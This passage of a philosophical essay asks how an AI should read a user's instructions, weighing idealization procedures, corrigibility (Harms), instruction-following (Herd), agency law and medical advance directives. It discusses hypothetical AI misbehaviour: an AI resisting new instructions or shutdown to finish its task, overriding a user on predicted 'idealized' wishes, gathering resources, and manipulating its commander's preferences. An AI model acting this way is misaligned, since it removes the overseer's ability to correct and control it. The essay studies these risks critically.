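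Philosophers of action had already debated this priority. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) proposes that persons differ from other animals because they have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug, but also wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Frankfurt holds that when this man takes the drug, the force that moves him is not his own, because he has sided with the desire to abstain. Ada's evening spending has the same structure if she wants to be moved by her resolution instead. Her procedural answer does too, since it concerns which of her desires should move the AI to act for her, just as the addict's higher-order desire concerns which desire should move him. If Frankfurt is right, her answer has a claim to represent her that her homesickness lacks.

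Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a higher-order desire is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't give it the authority to settle the conflict. A person can also have desires about her higher-order desires, and so on. Frankfurt had written that this series ends when somebody identifies decisively with one of her desires, but Watson found this arbitrary, since it seemed merely to forbid going a level higher. Sobel cites Michael Smith's similar complaint that theories which trace reasons to desires give no grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is strongest.

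In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt replied with an example from arithmetic. Someone who has done a sum can check it, then check the check, and so on forever. But if she stops because she is confident of the result, stopping isn't arbitrary, since she expects further checks to give the same result. Similarly, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind.

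This seems right as an account of how a person can make up her own mind, but it helps the AI less, for two reasons. First, the AI may know that Ada's belief is false, for example if it can predict that five more minutes of facts would change her mind about the cabin. Her commitment would still be decisive on Frankfurt's definition, because the definition depends on what she believes, but it would be odd for the AI to treat her answer as final because of a prediction of hers that it knows is wrong. Second, people can be wholehearted about anything. Ada may want the river without reservation and have only a tentative opinion about the cabin, especially if nobody has asked her about idealization procedures before. Frankfurt's reply would then favour the river over her procedural answer.

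Carlsmith's remaining objection is that if Ada's present view fixes the procedure, she can't be wrong about the procedure. The AI judges all her other attitudes by that view and has nothing to judge the view itself by. Yet people seem to make mistakes of this kind. Carlsmith imagines someone whose preferred way of reflecting would lock in a few beliefs early and leave that person permanently ignorant, and someone else who would happily stare at a whirling pattern that reprograms whoever looks at it. Suppose Ada's preferred procedure were to spend ten years reading only the letters her brother sent from the valley in the 1970s, and he lied about the river in all of them. Most people would want to tell her that she wouldn't choose that procedure if she knew more about it.

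### The procedure a better Ada would favour

That remark already appeals to an idealized Ada. If her actual views about procedures can be wrong, the AI could idealize a₁ before using it, going by the views she would have if idealized. But it needs a procedure to do that. It can't use the one a₁ names, because that is the one being questioned. If it uses the one an idealized Ada would pick, it needs to know how to idealize her, and the only answer available is "in the way she would want if idealized". A candidate procedure could at least endorse itself, meaning that the person it produces would choose it, but Carlsmith thinks a competent brainwasher could arrange that too.

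Carlsmith also tries mixing the two approaches by idealizing to some extent and then stopping, which leads to what he calls the "problem of arbitrary non-idealization". Suppose someone proposes that what is valuable for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Any unchecked step might contain a mistake that one more check would have caught. But if every step has to wait for its check, no step can go ahead, because each check also consists of steps. There is no natural place to stop unless the extra checking eventually stops changing the result.

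This is the claim called *Required* above, with a different motive. The AI understands Ada's last answer but worries that she got it wrong.

The problem is worse for the theory of value than for the AI. If an idealized Ada's wishes create the truth about what is valuable for her, and the number of copies affects those wishes, then what is valuable for her depends on a number that somebody made up. The AI only needs a procedure that it has good reason to prefer to the available alternatives, even if someone could improve it. Carlsmith says explicitly that this is a different problem from his. Still, people usually stop reflecting because they get tired or have other things to do, and an AI that can simulate another thousand years of Ada with little computation would need some other reason to stop.

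### Rosati's two tiers

Connie Rosati proposed a more disciplined mixture in 1996. Her guiding idea is that something can be good for a person only if it can matter to that person. Since people often don't care now about what would benefit them, she connects a person's good to what they care about in two steps, each with its own set of conditions.

*Ordinary optimal conditions* are the ones in which most people make most of their judgements, without the states that obviously distort judgement, such as being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. *Ideally authoritative conditions* improve a person's judgement to the point where she can't go wrong about her own good. Something can be good for a person only if

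(1) under ideally authoritative conditions she would want it for her actual self, when she considers her actual self's situation as someone about to step into it; and

(2) under ordinary optimal conditions she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

To adapt this for Ada, the AI has to wait until she is awake, sober and away from the photographs, then describe the woman in the cabin and ask whether Ada cares what that woman would want for her. If Ada does, the woman's wishes have some authority over her, and that authority comes from Ada herself rather than from a philosopher. If Ada says the woman sounds like a stranger, those wishes have no authority over her, however much the woman knows.

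The first condition may also change the result. The woman in the cabin has to want something *for actual Ada*, as if she were about to become Ada again. She may love the river for its own sake and want the dam to come down over forty years. But Ada left the valley half a century ago and won't live to see the project finished. Someone about to take her place might prefer the surviving meadow next door, which Ada could visit in the spring.

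Rosati's test improves on accepting whatever view Ada actually has, because a reply she gives in tears doesn't count. It also avoids Carlsmith's circle, because the AI can meet a rested and sober Ada. But Ada might care what the woman in the cabin would want and also what the woman in the rented room would want. The test then allows both procedures and gives the AI no way to choose between them. Rosati offered only a necessary condition, so this isn't a failure on her part, but the AI would need more.

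Like Warren's clear-headed speaker, Rosati's ordinary optimal person is already slightly idealized, and Ada didn't choose the idealization. Rosati chose the conditions, and an AI that used them would get them from its developers. Most of the conditions look harmless, since few people would want a drunk or delusional commander to settle the fate of a town. Excluding intense emotion is more doubtful. Ada might say that she only remembers what the valley was like when she is homesick enough to cry, and that on calm mornings she has forgotten what she is asking for. The AI could let her decide whether the calm Ada or the homesick one should answer, but it would first have to decide which of them to ask.

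Critics have attacked the two-tier view as a theory of what is good for people. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that it must be false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. Another worry is that people disagree about which conditions have authority. Many people, while sober, trust a gut feeling or a religious tradition more than a fully informed version of themselves. If so, no single description of the ideal conditions will satisfy the second requirement for everyone. Neither objection does much to weaken the AI's use of the test. The AI has to find out whose wishes to act on, not what would make Ada's life go well. And it has a single commander, so it can use whatever conditions she cares about. The list of ordinary optimal conditions is harder to adapt to her, because the AI needs some such list before it can find out what she cares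 about.

### Which Ada answers

All of this assumes that Ada has one view at a time and that the AI can learn it by asking. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mostly on ideas of the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, questions the first assumption. Its deliberately simple model describes a person as a set of parts p₁ to pₙ with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism Σ that turns what the parts want into action. One part of Ada wants the river, another wants to keep her savings, and a third would be ashamed to evict anyone. "What Ada wants" could then mean the output of Σ, what the separate parts want, or the output of a better mechanism, one that reaches a bargain in which no part could get more without another getting less.

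Each reading can go badly wrong. If a user says he wants to be more productive, an assistant that serves the output of Σ might try to make him care less about his friends, since they take up his time. If he asks for a holiday with his partner, an assistant that serves the parts might simulate years of inner dialogue, conclude that he secretly wants to leave, and book somewhere awful to hasten the break-up.

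A procedural answer comes out of Σ like everything else Ada says, so an AI that takes it as given had already chosen one of these readings before she spoke. If it idealizes the answer instead, say by giving every part of her more time and computing power to bargain with the others, some parts may gain at the expense of others regardless of how much they matter to her. The essay suggests that parts whose goals are easy to compute would have a systematic advantage. For example, the part that wants the river as it looked to a child could use up most of its resources working out what it wants, while the part that wants to save money already knows. If the parts also had beliefs of their own, a theorem by Andrew Critch would apply, which the essay calls "somewhat cruel". It shows that any optimal bargain among parties with different beliefs tends, over time, to favour the one whose beliefs best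 predict events. The part of Ada that remembers an empty valley would therefore lose influence because it is wrong about the town, even if nothing is wrong with its goals.

Asking Ada which part should prevail brings in her preferences about her preferences. The essay argues that naive attempts of this kind only move the conflict up a level, which is Watson's objection applied to machines.

The parts also change over the years. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an AI adviser that helps people live by their own standards. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice that brings her closer to the second. Suppose Ada's AI models her as hoping to become someone who never causes anyone to lose their home. When it reminds her of this, she says the model doesn't describe her. Lang sees three possible explanations: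 the model was never accurate, she has really changed since it was made, or it is still accurate and she is denying it because living up to it has become inconvenient.

If she is honest and knows herself, her wording separates the first two explanations, since "that was never me" suggests a bad model and "that isn't me any more" suggests a change. But someone making excuses will use the same words, and may believe them. An adviser that sticks to its model, which Lang calls dropping anchor, could miss a real change of heart. One that chases the horizon, accepting every revision, could end up acting on her excuses. Lang calls the choice between them the *Anchoring Problem*. An AI faces the same choice when it has an old procedural answer from Ada and hears a new one.

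Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. By default, the adviser sides with the outlook the user endorses when she deliberates. This default has to be open to challenge, because a person may act on a new value before she can defend it. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong, and an adviser that defended his considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in. So the adviser listens to the user's reasons for a change, and asks for better ones when the change is sudden, large and hard to explain. It never vetoes or coerces, though it may decline to update its model of her until she has made her case.

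That seems sensible for an adviser, because the user can ignore the advice and do as she likes. But Ada's AI carries out the work itself. If it doesn't accept her new answer, it either keeps acting on the old one or stops, and either way it isn't doing what she now says.

Lang also considers letting users choose the method by which their adviser accepts or challenges revisions, but rejects the idea as self-defeating. Whatever the user can choose, she can later revise. The adviser would have to assess that revision by the existing method, and if it approved, the method would lose the authority on which the approval rested. This argument may be too hasty, since a club can use its rule for changing the rules to change that very rule. But a difficulty remains even if the method can be used to change itself. Suppose that in January Ada tells the AI to ignore any change of mind until a month has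 passed. In June she says she has changed her mind and wants the AI to act on her changes of mind at once, beginning with this one. She is calm and sober on both occasions and means what she says. Under the January rule the AI should wait until July, but under the June rule it should act immediately.

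## Can a plain instruction end the regress?

If Ada loses patience with these questions, perhaps the simplest way to try to end them is to tell the AI, "Do what I said, and don't idealize this sentence." With the first half she answers q₁, how to read her order. With the second half she tries to answer q₂ and every later question of the same kind in advance, by telling the AI not to consider what a wiser Ada would have replied.

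But Ada's instruction ends the regress only if the AI already treats what she says as something to carry out, even if an idealized Ada would have said something else. The alignment researchers Max Harms and Seth Herd have each proposed building AIs that work this way. An AI built to serve the idealized Ada's wishes will instead work out that the idealized Ada might regret giving the instruction. If the real Ada adds "and I mean it", the AI has one more sentence to idealize, much as Achilles kept getting one more premise.

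### Taking an order as an order

Suppose Ada has now heard about the dam, the town and the surviving meadow next door, and still tells the AI to replant the slopes above the lake. An AI that aims at her idealized wishes treats this as evidence about them. Say it was 95 per cent sure beforehand that the idealized Ada would rather have the meadow, and it believes that people are three times as likely to insist on something if their idealized selves would want it too. Its odds in favour of the meadow fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 3. It is still 86 per cent sure, so it buys the meadow. If it had started out 99.9 per cent sure, it would have ended up 99.7 per cent sure. The better such an AI knows Ada, the less reason it has to defer to her, which alignment researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

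In *0. CAST*, the overview of an essay series, Harms (2024) proposes making *corrigibility* an AI's only goal. A corrigible AI, in his sense, regards itself as a tool that may have flaws, and works to keep its commander able to find and fix them. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI. Harms thinks the AI shouldn't pursue Ada's deepest wishes, even if it knew them, unless she told it to.

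Obedience follows indirectly from this goal. Harms has written short stories about Cora, a corrigible AI who serves a man called Prince. When Prince tells her to draw pictures of cats, Cora doesn't need to know what the cats reveal about his values. She draws them because his spoken commands are part of his power to correct her, and ignoring even one would reduce that power.

Harms uses a numerical example to distinguish corrigibility from satisfying a person's preferences. Suppose an action would be worth 100 to the commander if it went well and −100 if it went irreversibly wrong, with a 40 per cent chance of going wrong. The AI can't reach the commander, and the opportunity won't come again. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an AI that maximizes the commander's preferences might well go ahead. A corrigible AI would do nothing unless the commander had already ordered the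 action and confirmed that he understood the risk.

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) proposes "do what I mean and check" as the central goal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act across many domains as people do. The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, which Herd distinguishes from learning what they want. His model is a good employee. When her boss first asks for a certain report, she repeats back which report she will prepare, where she will get the information and when it will be ready. Even if she is quite certain that her boss deep down wants a holiday, she doesn't arrange a month's cover for him without asking. In an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (DWIM stands for "do what I mean"), Herd called "doing what this guy means by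 what he says" a perfectly coherent goal.

Neither AI was going to idealize Ada, so the second half of her instruction is nearly redundant. The first half could still mean either her literal words or what she had in mind. Herd's AI would go by what Ada had in mind and then check: "I'll replant the slopes and leave the dam and the town alone. Is that right?" This is an ordinary clarifying question, so it doesn't start a new series of questions.

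Both proposals also avoid the inconsistency of correcting Ada's order while taking her procedural answer as given, since Harms's and Herd's AIs accept both the order and the answer. Her wishes may still be faulty, so the AIs tell her what they know, move carefully and change course when she tells them to. Her answer doesn't have to be right, provided that she can replace it. She also doesn't need Frankfurt's decisive commitment, and can expect to change her mind next week.

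This seems to be the best argument for stopping at a plain instruction, and it is a good one when the AI's mistakes are easy to undo. It is much weaker for the dam, since no later instruction can restore the town that 2,000 people lost. In such cases the outcome depends almost entirely on the check beforehand, and so on how well the AI understands her. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models already grasped what people mean more than 90 per cent of the time, and thought this might be adequate if the commander asked questions diligently. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he is stricter about obedience itself, calling one failure in a thousand far too many for safety, though he thinks a well-designed agent might tolerate more.

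Supporters of these proposals can easily slip back into idealizing. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a blog essay in support of Harms, explains that a corrigible agent does what the user wants, meaning something like what a fully informed version of the user would want. This definition is meant to avoid the fate of King Midas, which is a reasonable aim. But what a fully informed user would want is Gabriel's informed preferences again, and an AI that pursued them would treat Ada's plain instruction as one more piece of evidence of what she would want if fully informed. Harms and Herd would instead have the AI warn Midas about his food and then wait for him to answer.

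### Cases Ada didn't foresee

While digging on the slopes, the AI discovers that the new trees would dry up a spring that a farm depends on. Ada has never heard of the spring, and nothing she said covers it. Under both proposals, the AI should report the problem and let her decide. Cora does the same when she finds a toxic by-product building up in a factory she runs. She suspects that Prince will order her to ignore it, but she still explains the options and their likely consequences to him and lets him decide.

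The instruction helps less when the AI can't ask what it means. Prince sends Cora out for bread, and in the shop she overhears two people saying that he can't tolerate gluten. She can't reach him, so she buys ordinary bread, because the shop takes returns and because following orders predictably matters more to her than satisfying his preferences. Harms counts this rigidity among the downsides of corrigibility. An AI that followed Herd's rule would presumably buy the gluten-free loaf, on the grounds that Prince meant bread he could eat. The two AIs would buy different bread, even though both would be obeying a plain instruction without idealizing anybody.

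Harms, who posts as Raelifin, thinks Herd's rule has a further gap. In an online comment, Harms imagines that Alice sends her agent to buy groceries. The agent has checked what she meant, and it has computing power to spare while it shops. It could think about nothing, keep checking that it has understood her, look for obstacles to getting the groceries, or think about ways to accumulate resources in case an obstacle turns up. The last would be alarming in a very capable AI, but "do what I mean" doesn't obviously exclude it, since Alice didn't mean anything about how the agent should use its spare computing power. Harms thinks corrigibility gives a clear answer here. Cora, for example, spends some of her free time rereading her journal for decisions that Prince might want to correct.

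Herd could fill the gap with background instructions, such as "don't gather resources unless I ask". He suggests that the two proposals might be nearly identical once a commander has given enough carefully considered background instructions. That may be true, but each instruction has unforeseen cases of its own, and the commander has to think of it first.

Corrigibility has trouble with unforeseen cases too, because the AI has to decide which option leaves the commander best able to correct it. When Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room, she blows it out, since Prince can relight a candle but can't get back the wax. She also tells him, in case he had a reason for wanting it lit. Deciding whether to plant the slopes is harder. If Ada is out of reach for two days, the AI can usually wait for her. But if the planting season ends tomorrow and the AI waits, she loses a year, and she is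 in her seventies. If it plants, it could ruin a farm. Harms accepts that every situation is irreversible to some extent, and says that an AI's caution should grow with the stakes. Ada's instruction doesn't cover how to weigh the loss of a year for her against the risk to a stranger's farm.

Harms himself leaves some cases unresolved. In one, an intruder holds Prince at gunpoint, and Prince orders Cora to shut down so that the intruder can alter her to serve him. If she obeys, Prince will probably lose her to the intruder, but refusing would defy a direct order and might get Prince shot. Harms isn't sure what a corrigible AI would do. He replies that corrigibility may be a simple idea with borderline cases, like the idea of a lake, which people understand even though they can argue about whether some body of water is one. This fits Wittgenstein's reply that people can grasp a rule without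 interpreting it, and it has the same limitation, because people's agreement about how to apply the idea comes from familiar cases.

Cora even asks a procedural question once. She has found strong evidence that the god Prince worships doesn't exist, and she thinks that learning this might leave him depressed. She doesn't trust her own guess about what to do, so she asks him how, in general, she should handle facts that could harm him. He tells her to ask a friend he trusts whether there is a harmless way of letting him know. If he had asked to hear everything, she would have told him. One question and one answer are enough, and she never wonders what an idealized Prince would have said. But this works partly because Prince has passed the question on to a friend, who now has to judge what Prince can bear to know.

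### When Ada gives a different instruction later

An AI whose top priority is to carry out the last instruction it received may resist new ones. Herd gives the example of an AI sent to fetch coffee. If somebody replaces that instruction, the coffee never arrives, so a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to prevent the replacement. Ada's AI might likewise avoid her calls until it had planted the last tree. Her plain instruction would then have ended the regress, but only by taking away her control over the AI, which Harms and Herd want her to keep.

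His suggested repair is to make the AI care more about the next instruction than about the current one. Developers could attach a standing instruction to every order, telling the AI that its first job is to accept and follow future commands and that the order itself comes second. However, an AI that cares most about following the next instruction has a reason to keep running so that it can receive one, and it may resist a command to shut down. Herd therefore adds another layer and gets a ranked list:

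1. Shut down if told to.
2. Stay open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the last instruction.

He admits that this feels like a "clumsy hack", but notes that current language models are fairly good at handling goals of different priority. He also thinks Harms's target avoids the problem and is probably better, though developers are less likely to adopt it. A corrigible AI never valued the coffee for its own sake, so it loses nothing it cares about when Ada changes her mind.

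More recent technical work aims at the same result without making corrigibility the only goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to convert nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes requested through designated channels, reportedly without reducing performance. The method relies on predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent changes without giving anything up. If this works for very capable AIs, the AI would accept a later instruction from Ada, but it would still have to decide what she meant and how the instruction bears on her earlier ones.

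Herd's list ranks openness to new instructions above the last instruction received, so Ada's June rule about changes of mind immediately replaces her January one. Cora would probably also adopt a new rule immediately, because she gives what Prince tells her now priority over any longer-term consideration.

If the newest instruction always wins, Ada can't commit herself in advance. Suppose she says one morning, "Never spend more than half my savings, whatever I tell you in the evenings." That evening she looks at the photographs and says, "Spend a little more, and don't idealize this sentence." The AI then spends the money despite her morning precaution. If the AI instead holds her to the morning instruction, then even an instruction as plain as the evening one doesn't settle what it should do. Herd says that an instruction-following AI should serve what its commander has told it in the past,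 what they would tell it now and what they will tell it in future. Something has to rank these when they conflict, and on his own list the developers have done so before Ada gives any instruction.

If Prince ordered Cora to sacrifice him to save five other people, she would check two or three times that he understood the order would kill him and that he was thinking clearly, and then she would obey. The first check is about facts, while the second is about his state of mind and comes close to Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions, which exclude drunkenness and intense emotion. An AI that asked whether Ada was thinking clearly in front of the photographs, and waited until morning if she wasn't, would be slightly idealizing a sentence that she had told it not to idealize. Most people would probably want the AI to do this, but it would not be following her instruction to the letter.

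### Monday-Max and Tuesday-Max

Both proposals depend on a distinction between what Ada tells the AI and what the AI knows she wants. Harms made this distinction with an example in an online exchange with Herd, who had suggested that a corrigible AI wants to do whatever its commander wants at all times.

On Monday, Max wants the Max of Tuesday to want to want to exercise. But Monday-Max is wary of changes to his mind and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks the corrigible AI should ignore Monday-Max's preferences and follow his instructions, while doing other things that keep it correctable, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An AI that did what he wanted might manipulate Tuesday-Max into the new attitude, since Monday-Max does want it. A corrigible AI could change his values if he ordered it to, but it wouldn't do so on its own initiative.

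Herd answered that he both wants and doesn't want an AI to manipulate him into wanting to exercise. Since he finds this confusing, he thinks his AI should find it confusing too, and should ask him when and how he would accept such influence. Harms replied that a person's confusion needn't confuse the AI, and that Herd's version had no clear boundary between guessing at preferences and listening to what someone says. A diary entry is strong evidence of what its writer wants, and so would be a scan of their innermost desires by microscopic machines, if it were possible. An AI that acts on all such evidence, and is confident that it knows best, won't shut down when its commander tells it to, because shutting down is a poor way to give them what they want.

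The two ended up closer than this suggests. Herd agreed that an AI could safely do what he wants instead of what he says only if it had exactly the right definition of "what I want". Conveying that definition would require solving the whole problem of teaching an AI a person's values. The AI might decide, for instance, that he would prefer a machine that gave him the experience of being a celebrated hero. He therefore wants the AI to guess no more than it has to.

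Harms's rule looks right for Monday-Max, because the wish and the instruction are easy to separate. The case is harder for an AI with Ada's plain instruction. Suppose that on Monday she wishes she cared about the townspeople as much as she cares about the river, but she doesn't want the AI to work on her feelings. The AI therefore only tells her facts, and she has time for just twenty. She will care about the town by Tuesday if it starts with the town's school, but not if it starts with the trout. Either choice influences what she wants, and so what she tells the AI to do next. The AI can't avoid this by sticking to her words, because its choice of facts helps determine them.

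Harms regards manipulation as the hardest part of corrigibility. His mathematical approach was to penalize an AI for moving its commander's values away from what they would have been if the AI didn't exist. He called this attempt half-baked, and a later note in *0. CAST* says that his formalism "failed catastrophically". Even if the mathematics worked, the penalty would be a problem in Ada's case. Without the AI, she might never have learned that the town was there. If learning about the town made her care about it, the AI would be penalized for telling her.

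In a comment on the same essay, a reader imagined a series of pictures that would warp the preferences of anyone who looked at them. One AI might regard a commander who had seen the pictures as the victim of an attack, while another might think the commander's new preferences were legitimate. The two AIs would behave identically until they became clever enough to produce such pictures. If an AI wrongly treats an honest change of mind as manipulation, its commander can no longer correct it. An AI that makes the opposite error can steer its commander towards orders that are easier to satisfy. Harms replied that the comment had identified the philosophically murkiest part of his plan.

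He advises developers to keep well away from unclear cases by starting with familiar tasks in which everybody agrees about what counts as manipulation, and training the AI to be passive outside them. Cora shows the intended behaviour. Prince gets drunk on Fridays, and she has discovered a drug that would end his desire for alcohol. She expects that he would later be glad if she slipped it to him, but she offers it openly and accepts his refusal. His predicted gratitude does not count as permission, because it would come from a Prince whom she had altered without asking.

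This is a sensible way to handle drugs and hypnotic pictures, which few people would confuse with honest persuasion. It helps less with choosing the order in which to present twenty true facts. To judge which order is fair to Ada, the AI needs a view of which influences on her produce wishes that are really hers, which is part of what an idealization procedure specifies. Ada can't settle this with another plain instruction, because the AI would have to know whether its selection of facts had improperly influenced that instruction too.

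### What patients say when somebody asks

Medical researchers have asked real people something close to the procedural question. In an advance directive, a patient gives instructions for her treatment in case she becomes unable to decide for herself. If that happens, her family and doctors may think her instructions are bad for her, so it matters how strictly she wanted them followed.

Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, interviewed 150 mentally competent dialysis patients. The researchers asked the patients whether they would want to continue or stop dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. Then they asked how much leeway each patient's doctor and surrogate (the person who would decide on the patient's behalf) should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests.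 Thirty-nine per cent of patients granted no leeway, 19 per cent a little, 11 per cent a lot and 31 per cent complete leeway. The patients also disagreed about which factors should count in the decision, such as pain, the cost to the family or religious belief.

About four in ten patients gave the plain instruction, and three in ten said something closer to "you decide". An AI would misjudge most of these patients if it assumed they all wanted strict obedience, and would misjudge the largest group if it assumed they all wanted latitude. Sehgal and colleagues recommended asking patients how strictly they want others to follow their directives, which is in effect the procedural question.

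Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) offered patients a starker choice. They asked them what they would want if they lost the capacity to decide, either for others to follow their stated preferences about resuscitation or for their family and doctor to decide. The patients came from two American studies. SUPPORT followed seriously ill people in hospital, and HELP followed hospital patients aged 80 or over. In SUPPORT, 504 of the 646 patients who answered (78 per cent) chose family and doctor, as did 363 of 513 (71 per cent) in HELP. These shares are higher than Sehgal's, perhaps partly because patients had no intermediate option such as "a little leeway".

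Later researchers have called such wishes *process preferences*, meaning preferences about how others should make a decision rather than what they should decide. For *Micromanaging Death* (2005), Nikki Ayers Hawkins and colleagues interviewed older adults and their surrogates and found that few wanted to control end-of-life care through detailed instructions about particular treatments. Most preferred to express general goals and values and leave the surrogate some discretion.

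These studies show that people can say how they want their instructions read, that their answers differ a great deal, and that many of them grant leeway. It is less clear how far these findings apply to Ada. In Sehgal's study, the leeway was to act in the patient's best interests, which may differ from what the patient would want if fully informed. The patients were also thinking of a husband or daughter and a doctor deciding whether to continue one familiar treatment. Someone who would give her daughter "complete leeway" to stop dialysis might not trust anyone with the much greater power that complete leeway would give an AI that can take down a dam.

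Unlike a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease, Ada can notice a mistake and correct it, which also affects the main argument for a plain instruction. Some patients may have granted leeway because they wouldn't be able to revise their instructions later. If so, a commander who stays in charge might grant less. But she might instead grant more, since she could always withdraw it.

AI may soon make the medical question less hypothetical. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use what similar people say they want to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing. Doctors could use such a tool to fill gaps in a directive or to argue for overriding it. A patient who grants no leeway could consistently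 let doctors use it to fill gaps but not to argue for overriding the directive.

Closer evidence for Ada's case would come from experiments in which people chose how strictly an AI assistant should read their requests and then lived with the results. Harms's proposal had not yet been through even more basic tests by late 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that October, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his essays, meaning no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested the idea in practice.

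## Can a default end it?

A default is in place before Ada speaks, whereas the AI has to wait for an instruction and then interpret it. Harms's and Herd's proposals depended on a default, since their AIs treated Ada's words as orders before she had told them to. Lawyers have relied on defaults for much longer, because people have always hired others to act for them and been vague about what they wanted.

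### If Ada had hired a person

Suppose Ada had hired a man called Bell instead of using an AI, and they later disagreed about what he had done to the valley. An American court might well consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of the law in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute.

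Under section 2.02, Bell has authority to do what Ada's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. His authority depends on how he reasonably understands her words and objectives when he decides how to act. If he knows what she means by a phrase, he must follow that meaning. Otherwise, he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the circumstances he has notice of, and his fiduciary duty to act loyally for her benefit.

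The series ends here because Bell only has to be reasonable. Perhaps Ada meant the exact meadows of 1970 by "restore" and never told him. If a reasonable person would have heard a request to plant trees, Bell had authority to plant them, and he didn't need to ask which kind of reading she preferred. But once he has driven up the valley and seen the town, he can hardly claim a reasonable belief that she wanted him to remove it. Another section of the Restatement requires him to make a reasonable effort to tell her about such things.

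Bell does little idealizing when he infers Ada's objectives from what she has conveyed and from the circumstances in which she hired him. He would struggle to show that he had authority to spend her money on the meadow next door, however sure he was that a better-informed Ada would have wanted it. He should call her and tell her about the meadow instead.

The standard of "a reasonable person in the agent's position" relies on a great deal of shared background. Bell has spent his life asking for things, doing things for others and being misunderstood, and so has the judge. It is much harder to say what a reasonable person would do in the position of an AI that knows ten thousand facts about the valley and can simulate ten years of Ada's reflection, because nobody has been in that position. The rule about circumstances the agent has notice of is also easy for Bell to follow, since he knows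 only a few dozen relevant things, but an AI has notice of nearly everything.

Bell can also safely stop asking because Ada can sue him if he has been unreasonable, and money would make up for most of the harm he is likely to have done. Money would not make up for much of the harm if he had moved a town.

### Reading an Act of Parliament

The Interpretation Act 1978 sets default meanings for words in British Acts of Parliament. Suppose that the valley is in Wales and that an Act requires "a person who floods land" to compensate "the owner" within three months. The electricity company might argue that it isn't a person, and that the meadows stopped being land when the lake covered them. Both arguments fail under the Interpretation Act, because "person" includes a company and "land" includes land covered with water. A month means a calendar month, and the singular includes the plural, so two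 sisters who own a field together can claim as its owner.

Nobody has to ask Parliament what it meant by "land", partly because the people who draft Acts know about the 1978 Act and write with it in mind. Writer and reader share the same default. Ada has probably never read the document her AI's developers wrote, so she can't choose her words to fit it.

These rules apply "unless the contrary intention appears", so somebody has to decide whether it does, and the Act contains no method for deciding. Section 22 applies the Act to itself, but this doesn't help, since a reader who can't tell what counts as a contrary intention in other Acts won't be able to tell in this one. More generally, H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty about other rules, but that they also use general words, which need interpreting too.

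In practice a judge decides, other judges may hear an appeal, and the Supreme Court's decision is final. The company then pays or doesn't. Law professors can always ask further questions about what the judgment meant, but no answer is required for the court's order to take effect.

### Defaults for Claude and ChatGPT

Developers of deployed AI have written defaults that resemble Bell's more than Parliament's, since they describe good judgment and define few words. Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against interpreting requests too literally or too liberally, and it distinguishes the immediate request from the deeper goal behind it. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but needn't fix them. If the programmer wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns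 and should then respect the programmer's wishes.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistant to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. The assistant may consider the plausible unstated goals of users, developers, third parties and OpenAI. But it shouldn't pursue goals on its own in ways the instructions don't state or logically dictate. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, it can suggest what to say but shouldn't message the colleague itself.

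Both companies let deeper goals shape how the AI reads a request and what it mentions, but give them much less power to justify acts nobody asked for. Under either document, Ada's AI should tell her about the meadow next door and wait, and should ask before it touches the dam. So they have settled on roughly what the law expects of Bell, which is the second row of the table, with the third row as advice.

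Anthropic also gives Claude a default for interpreting the constitution, which is itself a default. Where the text needs interpreting, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document the most coherent version of itself, judging by the text, Anthropic's explanations and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions. This is sensible, and close to how many judges treat a constitution. But two readings can both be coherent, and no court can choose between them in the middle of a conversation, so Claude has to rely on its own reading for the moment. Anthropic can correct that reading later through training or a revised text, but this doesn't undo an order that Claude has already carried out.

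### Doubting the default

Suppose developers built Ada's AI to follow what speakers meant, but it starts to suspect that it should follow what speakers would want if fully informed. It may wonder whether it should still follow a default it now doubts.

In *Metanormative Regress*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney discusses a general version of this problem, which is how someone should decide what to do when she is unsure which basic principles are correct, for example whether Kant or the utilitarians were right about morality. There are several competing rules. Under "My Favorite Theory", she follows the principle she considers most probable. Under "My Favorite Option", she chooses the act that is most likely to be permissible. Under a third rule, she maximizes *expected choiceworthiness*. For each act, she averages how much reason each principle gives her to do it, weighted by how probable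 she thinks the principle is, and she chooses the act with the highest average.

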